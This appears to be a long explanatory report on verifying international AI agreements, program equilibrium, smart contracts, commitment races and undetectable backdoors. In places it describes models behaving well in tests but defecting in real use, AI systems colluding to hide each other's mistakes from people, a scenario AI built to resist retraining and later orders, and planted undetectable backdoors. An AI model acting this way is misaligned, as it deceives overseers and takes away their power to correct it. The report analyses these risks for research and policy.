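*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the declared uses of compute and showing that there are no large undeclared ones. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller projects would remain private.

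The second task requires accurate records. Suppose a country has five million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. At the speed in the earlier example, the missing 50,000 could perform 10²⁶ calculations in about two months. A country that could plausibly claim to have lost 1% of its chips could therefore break the limit several times a year.

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres. Very few factories make advanced chips, and a state could divide a secret training run among many small sites that would be hard to find. A registry would record each chip as it left the factory, and inspectors would later check that it was still where it should be. Aarne and Petrie say consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt, because someone buying enough of them for a large cluster would attract attention.

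Chips could also help to prove where they are. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem further away. This is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from elsewhere. Barnett, citing work by Harack and colleagues among others, wants the next generation of chips to require such checks in order to work.

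Power use may reveal a large hidden site. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. But 10,000 chips need only 14 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Barnett thinks that images, power infrastructure and supply-chain records would be most useful for military sites that a state will not let inspectors enter.

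People who work on a secret project can report activity that satellites cannot see. If a project needs 200 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. Baker and colleagues warn that interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Both methods will become less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people. This is a serious weakness in an agreement meant to prevent recursive self-improvement.

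### Which method catches which kind of cheating

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so a state that defeats one may still be caught by another. The table combines them with the registries and inspections recommended by Scher and Thiergart and by Aarne and Petrie.

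| Method | Cheating it could reveal | When states could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in declared data centres | Removing chips or adding unregistered ones | At once, if states allow them in |
| Registry of chips and factories | Diverting chips or making them secretly | A basic version fairly soon; full coverage would take longer |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Using chips declared for answering users in a large training run | Fairly soon, with small changes to existing technology |
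| Security features in chips | False claims about what declared chips did | Basic versions exist; strong ones need years of work |
| Devices that monitor data between chips | Hidden work on declared chips | Perhaps two years for a version that fits existing chips; longer for the strongest |
| Power meters, combined with reruns of declared work | Chips that do more work than their owner declares | After further research and trials |
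| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that enough people know about | Soon, with little new technology |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Now |
| Satellite images and power records | Large hidden data centres | Now, as a supplement |

The limits on data links, for example, require little access to secrets. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but they could not usefully join a large training run, which involves exchanging far more data.

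Sacks's claim is roughly right about what states could verify today without intruding on each other, but wrong about what is possible. Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. In the extreme case, a state could switch off its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Barnett considers this a last resort, because the state would lose the use of the chips. States have usually refused to give inspectors access, but better technology would reduce how much they need.

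Verification also doesn't have to catch every violation immediately. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, two states can keep an agreement or restart the race. Suppose the present balance of power is worth 1 to a state, winning the race 1.5 and losing it 0. A state that cheats has a 75% chance of winning, but the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a catastrophe is also worth 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, slightly more than keeping the agreement. If a catastrophe is even a little worse than losing, keeping the agreement is the better choice.

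If slow detection gave a cheating state a 95% chance of winning, cheating would be worth about 1.28 to it before counting the catastrophe. The state would then keep the agreement only if it thought a catastrophe would do it more than 2.8 in harm. The result also depends on how much the state wants to win. If winning were worth 3, the state would be better off cheating even with a 75% chance of success, unless a catastrophe would do it more than 10 in harm.

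In this model, chips that only prove what they have done may keep the peace better than chips that enforce rules. If one state stops providing proof, its rival can respond at once. But if the rules are locked into the chips, a state that has secretly learned to break them may gain a lead while its rival is still bound by them. Enforcement would be better if a violation lasting only hours could be decisive, but Aarne and Petrie don't find that plausible at present.

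### Why the task is getting harder

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, then in two years training it in the same amount of time would take about 1,100 chips at the lower rate and about three at the higher rate. The range is too wide to say how long a limit on training would remain useful, but even at the lower rate inspectors would soon have to monitor much smaller clusters.

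Chips are also spreading through ordinary sales and through smuggling, which leaves no reliable records. Better distributed training could let a developer combine many small clusters that each comply with the rules. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a competent state might evade both measures.

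Barnett classifies these changes by how easily governments could reverse them. They could repair a monitoring system that someone had learned to deceive. Recovering chips that had spread around the world would be difficult, and making researchers forget a better training method would be almost impossible. Eliminating a dangerous model once it exists would also be almost impossible. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so no state could prove that it had deleted every copy.

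Aarne and Petrie are less worried about cheaper training because better methods also help those with the most compute, who can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Verification would then have to cover only the most capable models, and states could keep adjusting the limits. This is a good answer if the aim is to stop one power from getting far ahead of the others. But a model does not become safer when rival models improve, so the answer is weak if some models are too dangerous for anyone to have. Barnett's institute, MIRI, is mainly concerned with such models, which explains much of the disagreement.

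Barnett recommends several steps that governments could take without a treaty: find out where existing chips are, encourage small customers to rent remote access to chips instead of buying them, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept verification. The first two would cost fairly little. The third could backfire with China, whose state media already describe calls for continued chip restrictions as containment. If China responded by building its own complete chip industry, other states would find it much harder to count Chinese chips.

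## Can AI systems bind themselves by showing each other their code?

Chips and inspections enforce a promise from outside. An AI system acting on its own behalf might instead show its rival the program that will decide whether it keeps the promise. People can't do this, because nobody can read another person's brain, and governments can do it only roughly, by publishing their laws. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied games whose players are programs that can read one another.

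### Cooperation between identical programs

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two powers get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Game theorists call holding back "cooperating" and racing "defecting". Now suppose the two play only once, and each submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing for it.

A very simple program makes cooperation stable by cooperating if the other program's code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that Howard and McAfee had already described such a program when Moshe Tennenholtz presented it again in 2004. Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium,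 meaning a set of programs in which no player can do better by submitting a different one.

Many other outcomes become stable too. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The first player still accepts because the second player's program would always defect against any other program, leaving the first player with at most 1. Any deal that gives both players more than 1 can be stable this way. Reading code therefore makes unfair deals as enforceable as fair ones, and it doesn't help the players choose between them.

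The simple program is also fragile. Suppose one developer writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect", and another writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The two programs follow the same rule, but they would defect against each other because their text differs. Even an extra space would cause this. Rivals could agree on the exact code beforehand, but they would then have to make every later correction together.

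### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues proposed a more robust program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though what each does depends on what the other does. Suppose a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement. This is less obvious than it sounds, because a consistent system that includes arithmetic cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true.

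Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If both A and B are provable, both are therefore true.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each of them separately.
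4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Both programs find the proof they need and cooperate.

The argument depends on what the programs do, so it still works if their developers write them differently or in different programming languages. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but Andrew Critch later showed that two such programs still cooperate if each checks all proofs up to a sufficient length.

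Whether programs cooperate depends on which proof they look for. Consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same as for two copies of FairBot, with the two actions swapped. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved an open problem by proving what happens when this program meets one like FairBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and the rules of proof treat both words alike, so the two programs must do opposite things. The one like FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, while the other cooperates and gets 0.

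FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but exploits programs that cooperate with everyone. An AI power might not want to do the same, since exploiting a harmless neighbour could alarm the others.

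### Cooperation by simulation

If the opponent is a large neural network that nobody understands, it may be difficult or impossible to prove what it will do, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. It is much easier to run the opponent's program and see what it does. But if two programs each tried to simulate the other and copy what it did, the simulations would never end.

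Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a little randomness. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies it. Suppose that A and B both use this program and that ε is 5%:

1. A has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates B.
2. The simulated B also has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates A, and so on.
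3. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program that was simulating it copies this, the program above that does the same, and in the end the real A cooperates.

The chance that the chain is still running after *n* steps is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.6% after 100 steps and keeps falling towards zero. A's decision takes (1 − ε)/ε = 19 simulations on average.

Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time against a program that always defects. The defector gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 on average, below the 3 it could get by cooperating. If ε were 1%, the defector would get 1.03, but two copies of Oesterheld's program would need 99 simulations on average to reach a decision.

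| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with exact copies | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |

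Programs that rely on proof can also cooperate with programs that rely on simulation, as Oesterheld explains in the interview and in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Suppose a program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead its opponent to cooperate. It can easily prove this about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. Rival developers therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance.

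Simulation gets harder with more than two players. With three, each program has two opponents to simulate. If ε is 5%, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 more, which leads to about 600 simulations at the tenth level, and the process might never end. The programs can avoid this by using the same random numbers, so that all the simulations at one level stop together. Without shared numbers, two programs may also get different results when they simulate a third, and one may punish it while the other cooperates. Several AI powers would therefore need a source of randomness that none of them controlled, as they would for random checks of training records.

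### Revealing secrets on conditions

Reading code helps with the commitment problem, but rivals may also fight because they have private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether country 2 is strong or weak.

Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and each side loses a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. A strong country 2 will accept no less than 70% of the territory, and a weak one no less than 30%. If country 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 30%. It keeps 70% if country 2 is weak and fights a war worth 10% to it if country 2 is strong, for an average of 64%. Offering 70% would leave it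 with only 30%. A strong country 2 therefore goes to war, although both countries would prefer a peaceful split, such as one that gave 80% to country 2.

Country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 won't attack a site at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If it learned which site was weak, it would attack. If the attack would do enough damage, country 2 is better off keeping the inspectors out and fighting. Iraq's fear of what inspectors would learn created a similar problem before 2003.

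Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution lets programs decide what to reveal as well as what to do. Country 2's program would reveal its secrets only to a program that was certain to offer the agreed split and leave the weak point alone. Any other program would learn nothing and face punishment. They prove that this can make any efficient outcome stable, provided each player does at least as well as it would if the others punished it. They also adapted Oesterheld's program to do this, although its small chance of cooperating outright leaves it slightly exploitable.

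The result depends on three demanding assumptions: a player can hide its secrets but can't fake them, each side can confirm that the code it has read really controls what the other does, and reading the code doesn't reveal the secrets. To meet the last one, Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest storing private data separately from the decision-making code, or having copies of the two AI systems inspect each other inside a secure box that lets out only their decisions. They acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for any of this.

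For states, the program would also have to control the armed forces. If country 1's generals could overrule the program, they could learn the location of the weak point and attack anyway.

### Why neural networks are harder to trust

FairBot's code shows exactly how it decides. The code that runs a language model is also fairly short, but it reveals almost nothing about what the model will do, because that depends on billions of weights. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, but not what those weights will produce next time. Nobody could test every case either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible requests of just ten tokens.

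Two AI powers that used the same open-weight model could confirm this by comparing fingerprints of the weights. Matching weights wouldn't make the two copies identical programs in Tennenholtz's sense, since each owner could give its copy different instructions. The powers would also have to compare those instructions and any other information that might affect the model's choice.

Oesterheld's approach looks more promising for neural networks, because a rival can run a model without understanding it. In practice, this means testing the model in simulated negotiations. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that may see only part of the evidence about their opponents. They prove that if each player could always replace its program with one that looked the same to its opponent but acted differently, reading programs would add nothing. The only stable outcomes would be those of the ordinary game,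 so both sides would defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Tests therefore need to rule out at least some of these replacements.

A model might cooperate in every test of its behaviour but defect when it detected a real negotiation, either because it had worked out the difference itself or because its developer had built in a hidden back door. Tests can deter cheating only if the model can't tell them apart from real situations. That may be possible for routine trade between AI agents, which produces thousands of similar cases. It is much harder for a one-off decision, such as whether to strike a rival's data centres.

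Partial evidence can still help. Duclaux and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma with eight simple programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. When the programs could see everything about their opponents, mutual defection remained an equilibrium, but in simulations where higher-scoring programs became more common, every starting population ended in full cooperation. The programs generally cooperated less when they could see less. Because the experiment used a fixed set of hand-picked programs, it is weak evidence of how much transparency language models would need.

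*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explores the use of evidence that is easier to obtain, where each program learns only how similar its opponent is to itself. Two powers could estimate this similarity by comparing their models' answers to many questions, without revealing the weights. However, a model could defeat this method too by imitating its rival during the comparison and then changing its behaviour.

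Duclaux and colleagues study transparency mainly to prevent some kinds of cooperation. Developers often use one AI system to check another, and systems that can read each other might agree to hide each other's mistakes. The methods that could keep autonomous AI powers at peace might therefore also help them act together against people.

### What happened when language models played

Early tournaments between programs that could read each other's code were discouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are much better at reading code than those programs were.

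Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand other programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88% of the time when the researchers had replaced the strategies' revealing names and 84% when they had scrambled almost every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

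The researchers then had copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The programs could read their opponent's code, and after every ten rounds the models could study what had happened and rewrite their programs. The researchers told one group of models to maximise their score, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to deceive where it helped. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other.

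The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately to exploitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate which kinds of model would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the models that simply maximised their score took over.

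This is weak evidence for program equilibrium. Repeated play can encourage cooperation by itself, because a player can punish defection in the next round. The programs also relied on their opponents' code mostly at the start, and later responded more to their opponents' past moves. If a rival makes a bid for dominance, there may be no later round in which to punish it.

Glass used plain-language descriptions of strategies instead of code. One player, the "dictator", reads the other's description and decides whether to share a sum of money equally or take all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out what each of nine strategies would do against every other. The most successful strategy was to share with anyone who would share in return. The strategy that always took everything came last, because only the one that always shared would share with it.

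Two cooperative strategies also clashed. One refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters, and the other refused to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional giver. So each took everything from the other. AI powers that all wanted to cooperate could likewise end up in conflict if they disagreed about whom to punish.

Glass's game favours cooperation, since a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. The referee also ensured that every player followed its published strategy. Real rivals would have to do this themselves, and the experiment doesn't show how.

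### Smart contracts as outside enforcers

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI assistants able to read each other's code could make agreements easier to enforce, even between states, because each party could test in advance whether the others would comply. But these tests only predict what an assistant would do, and a government could overrule its assistant or switch it off. An enforcer outside the AI could penalize a breach whether the assistant or the government decided on it.

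A smart contract could be such an enforcer. Suppose each power in the prisoner's dilemma deposits 2 points, and if one races, the contract gives its deposit to its rival. Losing the deposit makes racing the worse choice, and a power that holds back while its rival races now gets 2 instead of 0. Nobody needs to understand either side's neural network, because the contract is a short program that both can read. As *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out, smart contracts can also inspect each other, which makes them similar to Tennenholtz's programs.

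A smart contract is trustworthy only if its code has no mistakes and no party controls enough of the blockchain's computers to rewrite the record. The contract also needs accurate information about what happened. If two AI agents are exchanging digital payments, the blockchain records whether each has paid. But a contract enforcing an agreement between two states to limit AI training needs outside reports, such as signed receipts from tamper-resistant chips, and false reports will cause it to penalize the wrong side.

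Smart contracts are therefore better suited to AI agents that trade with each other than to states that fear for their survival. As with an escrow, no deposit is likely to be worth as much as world domination. The value of a deposit held on a blockchain also depends on people continuing to accept it, and a dominant power might be able to stop them.

### Building a new AI together

Rivals could avoid reading each other's existing AI systems by replacing them. In an idea discussed on LessWrong under the name "joint construction", two AI powers build a new AI together and hand power to it:

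1. They agree on what the new AI should do, including how it should divide the benefits between them.
2. They build it in a place that both monitor, so that each can see which code, data and chips go into it.
3. Each gives the new AI control of its resources and shuts down its old system.

A jointly built AI could solve the declining state's problem. That state would keep the peace in return for a third of the later prize, but it can't trust its rival to hand over the share. If the AI controlled the prize, it could transfer that share every year, and the stronger side could no longer refuse.

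The best-known illustration is in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. In one ending, an American and a Chinese superintelligence negotiate a treaty and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 is designed to uphold the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. The two systems also design tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1, and these gradually replace the old ones. But the Chinese AI is pursuing its own aims, so the treaty reflects those aims and not necessarily China's. A treaty between AI systems protects the countries behind them only if each system is loyal to its country.

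Even loyal negotiators would need to know that the new AI would do what they had agreed. Watching the training shows what goes into a neural network, but not how it will behave afterwards. The more capable side might also know how to plant hidden behaviour that the other could not find. The weaker side, which needs the guarantee most, would be less able to check it. Joint construction therefore still requires developers to solve the alignment problem, because they must be able to give an AI lasting aims and prove to a suspicious rival that they have done so.

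The handover has its own risks. A power that hands over everything first is at its rival's mercy. The two could take turns in small steps, as with locking chips into a rule, but this would not reveal chips or weapons that one of them had secretly kept. A mistake in the new AI's aims could also be permanent, because if its makers could easily correct the AI, the stronger of them might be able to capture it.

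If Consensus-1 controlled both sides' armed forces and industry, it would also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so the rivals would have kept the peace by ending the multipolar world. They could instead give a jointly built AI a narrower job, such as examining confidential training records from both sides and reporting only whether either had broken the agreed limit. Human inspectors could test the AI on records with known violations, and either side could still withdraw if the AI made mistakes. This would leave enforcement to the two powers but require far less trust in an AI that neither fully understands.

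## When do tools for secrecy and binding promises make conflict worse?

A smart contract can carry out a threat as reliably as it can hand over a deposit when someone breaks a promise. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example. B can keep a coin or give it to A, who then decides whether to start a nuclear war that would destroy them both. Normally B keeps the coin, because A would gain nothing by starting the war. But if A first deploys a contract that starts the war unless A receives the coin, and B can read the contract, B hands the coin over.

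### Extortion by contract

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) analyzes what player A can gain by deploying a contract first when player B can respond with its own. In simple two-player games, A can secure any outcome the two could reach together that B prefers, even slightly, to the worst outcome A can force on B. For example, if they are dividing 100 points and A can leave B with nothing, A can demand 99, since B prefers 1 to 0. If the worst A can do is leave B with 40, B must get a little more than 40. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because A can always deploy an empty contract, but how much A gains depends on how much harm it can threaten.

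B can't necessarily protect itself by promising to retaliate, because A's contract can respond to B's promise. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the sealed letters in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. A letter calling for retaliation would then cause the attack it was meant to deter.

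Everyday contracts can have the same weakness. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two escrow schemes for online sales. In one, a seller could use a contract to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that had arrived, which cost the buyer a deposit. The other scheme was safe. Checking for this weakness is easy with only two players who each see every move, but intractable in general with more players. Several AI powers enforcing a treaty by smart contract might therefore be unable to confirm that nobody could exploit it.

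### The race to commit first

Suppose two powers want the same territory, and each can demand it or yield. The payoffs below, from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, make this a game of chicken.

| | B yields | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| A demands | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

If A irrevocably commits to its demand and B finds out in time, B yields, because 0 is better than −3. B would like to do the same to A, so each wants to commit first. If both commit before either learns what the other has done, they go to war.

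Suppose each power has one chance to lock in a demand, without seeing the other's choice, and yields otherwise. If the rival locks in with probability *q*, locking in is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 2 − 5*q*, and yielding is worth 1 − *q*. Locking in is therefore better if *q* is below 25%. When each power locks in 25% of the time, neither can gain by changing its odds. Both then lock in, and go to war, 6.25% of the time. Each gets 0.75 on average, compared with 1 if both always yielded.

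Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem* describes the general problem for agents that care only about the future consequences of their choices. Such an agent threatens anyone likely to give in, and gives in to believable threats unless it worries about its reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other, which pushes each of them to commit early, before it has thought carefully about what it is committing to.

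Binding promises can lead to war even between agents that only want to resist bullying. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are dividing some resources. B can have up to 10 points, and each point it gives up provides 2 points to A, up to a maximum of 10. One fairness rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two gains, which gives A 10 and B 5. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, or about 6.7 points each. If A has bound itself to punish anyone who demands more than the first rule allows, and B has done the same with the second, each will punish the other for a demand the other considers fair.

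One objection is that advanced AI systems would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before they are wise enough to see it. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI system can bind itself more easily than a person can, by altering its code, and may have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is big. A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed a solution in April 2025, but within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the idea might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

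Governments seem less exposed to this kind of race than AI systems, because later leaders can repeal laws and officials can disobey orders. This makes governments' promises hard to believe, but it also lets them back out of a foolish threat. Giving an AI system or a contract control of the armed forces would remove that option.

### Making a clash less harmful

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose safe Pareto improvements to address this danger. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off. It is "safe" if that is true no matter how the two sides would otherwise have acted, so they don't need to agree on what a fair deal is or how likely war is.

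In their example, two countries claim a desert and leave the decision to representatives. Each representative can demand the desert or yield, and can do so with or without an army. Having an army is always better for a country, whatever the other does, so both raise one and play the game in the table above. The countries could instead give their representatives these instructions:

1. Don't raise an army, provided that the other country gives its representative the same instructions.
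2. If both of you demand the desert, treat this as being as bad as a war, worth −3, although without armies it is really worth 1 to each country.

The representatives now face the same numbers as before. Representatives who would have demanded the desert in the old game should also demand it in the new one, and neither side gives up any bargaining strength. But when both demand it, no war follows. If each demands it 25% of the time, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that they will gain without knowing this percentage, as long as they assume that representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way.

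*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that one side can adopt alone. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent leaves a market. Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

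The researchers wrote 101 such scenarios and checked whether language models reacted to both threats in the same way. Fine-tuning the models worked much better than simply instructing them. So did having a model rewrite the money-burning threat as an ordinary threat, then answer that in a separate conversation where it could not see the original. This second method also had the fewest side effects. The results suggest that developers can give an agent such a goal, but Alice must also believe the agent has it, which the experiment didn't test.

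Safe Pareto improvements are also harder to find when the players have no harmless substitute for war. The countries in the desert example have one, but the players in plain chicken do not. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that most earlier methods then fail, but that payments between the players help in some of these games and an outside investor helps in many more. Suppose a clash leaves each player with −9 points, and every other outcome gives the two of them 6 points in total. The players agree that if both make their demand, they will choose a peaceful outcome instead and pay the investor the 24 points this saves. Each still ends up with −9, so neither has a reason to play differently, and they share whatever the investor paid for the contract. If the investor expects each player to make its demand one time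 in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. This might suit trading companies, but no investor could collect a sum as large as the losses from a major war from two armed states.

The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. Each program works out what would happen by default. If the result would be wasteful, both switch to a better outcome, provided they have named the same one. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player will want a program that secures them at least the lowest payoff they would get across all efficient outcomes. In the territory game, that payoff is 0, the same as yielding, instead of −3. The players must be confident that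 nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

Safe Pareto improvements don't help a power whose rival has already locked in a demand and a punishment. They are therefore most useful if developers build them in before AI systems make any other binding commitments. They could also tempt governments to appoint more aggressive representatives, since a clash would no longer do harm. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies a kind of safe Pareto improvement that would be easier for states to check because it relies on promises such as disarmament, where the other side can observe a breach.

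### When the power to prove strength does harm

Cryptographic proofs could let a state show that it is strong without revealing why. This might prevent a war caused by a rival underestimating it. But once strong states can prove their strength, a state that offers no proof looks weak.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. The attacker thinks the two types are equally likely. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first.

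| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses the minor attack. Both strong and weak defenders then get 2.

With the AI, a strong defender gets 3 by proving its strength, because the attacker then stays away. The attacker therefore concludes that a silent defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 half the time, an average of −3.5. The AI tries only to help the defender, and everything it reveals is true, but the defender's average is 5.5 points lower than it would be without the AI.

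A binding promise that the AI will stay silent restores the payoff of 2. The defender has to make the promise before anyone knows whether it is strong or weak. A defender that already knows it is strong would rather prove it, and if only weak defenders signed, signing would reveal their weakness. The penalty for breaking the promise also has to be more than the 1 point a strong defender would gain by breaking it.

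A promise to stay silent doesn't always help. If the attacker believes the defender is strong with probability *s* and learns nothing from its silence, a major attack is worth 3 − 5*s* to the attacker, a minor attack 2 − *s*, and no attack 2*s*. When *s* is below 1/4, the attacker launches a major attack anyway, and the promise only prevents a strong defender from averting it by revealing its strength. The attacker chooses the minor attack when *s* is between 1/4 and 2/3, and doesn't attack when *s* is above 2/3. A state that everyone expects to be weak should therefore keep the right to prove that it is strong.

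Proofs that a state has kept to a treaty work the same way, but their effect is useful because the states that stay silent are mostly cheating. Rivals would do well to develop these proofs and to agree early, while their relative strength is still uncertain, rather than publish proofs of military strength.

### Back doors that no inspector can find

A state that runs a rival's AI model on its own chips has to trust that the rival hasn't planted a back door, which would make the model misbehave when its input contains a secret signal. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a builder can hide a back door so well that no efficient test will find it. They proved this separately for inspectors with different levels of access, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random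 Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

| What the inspector can see | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers to chosen inputs | Any | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| The whole model and its training data | Some simple networks with random features | Certain faint patterns in high-dimensional noise are impractical to find |

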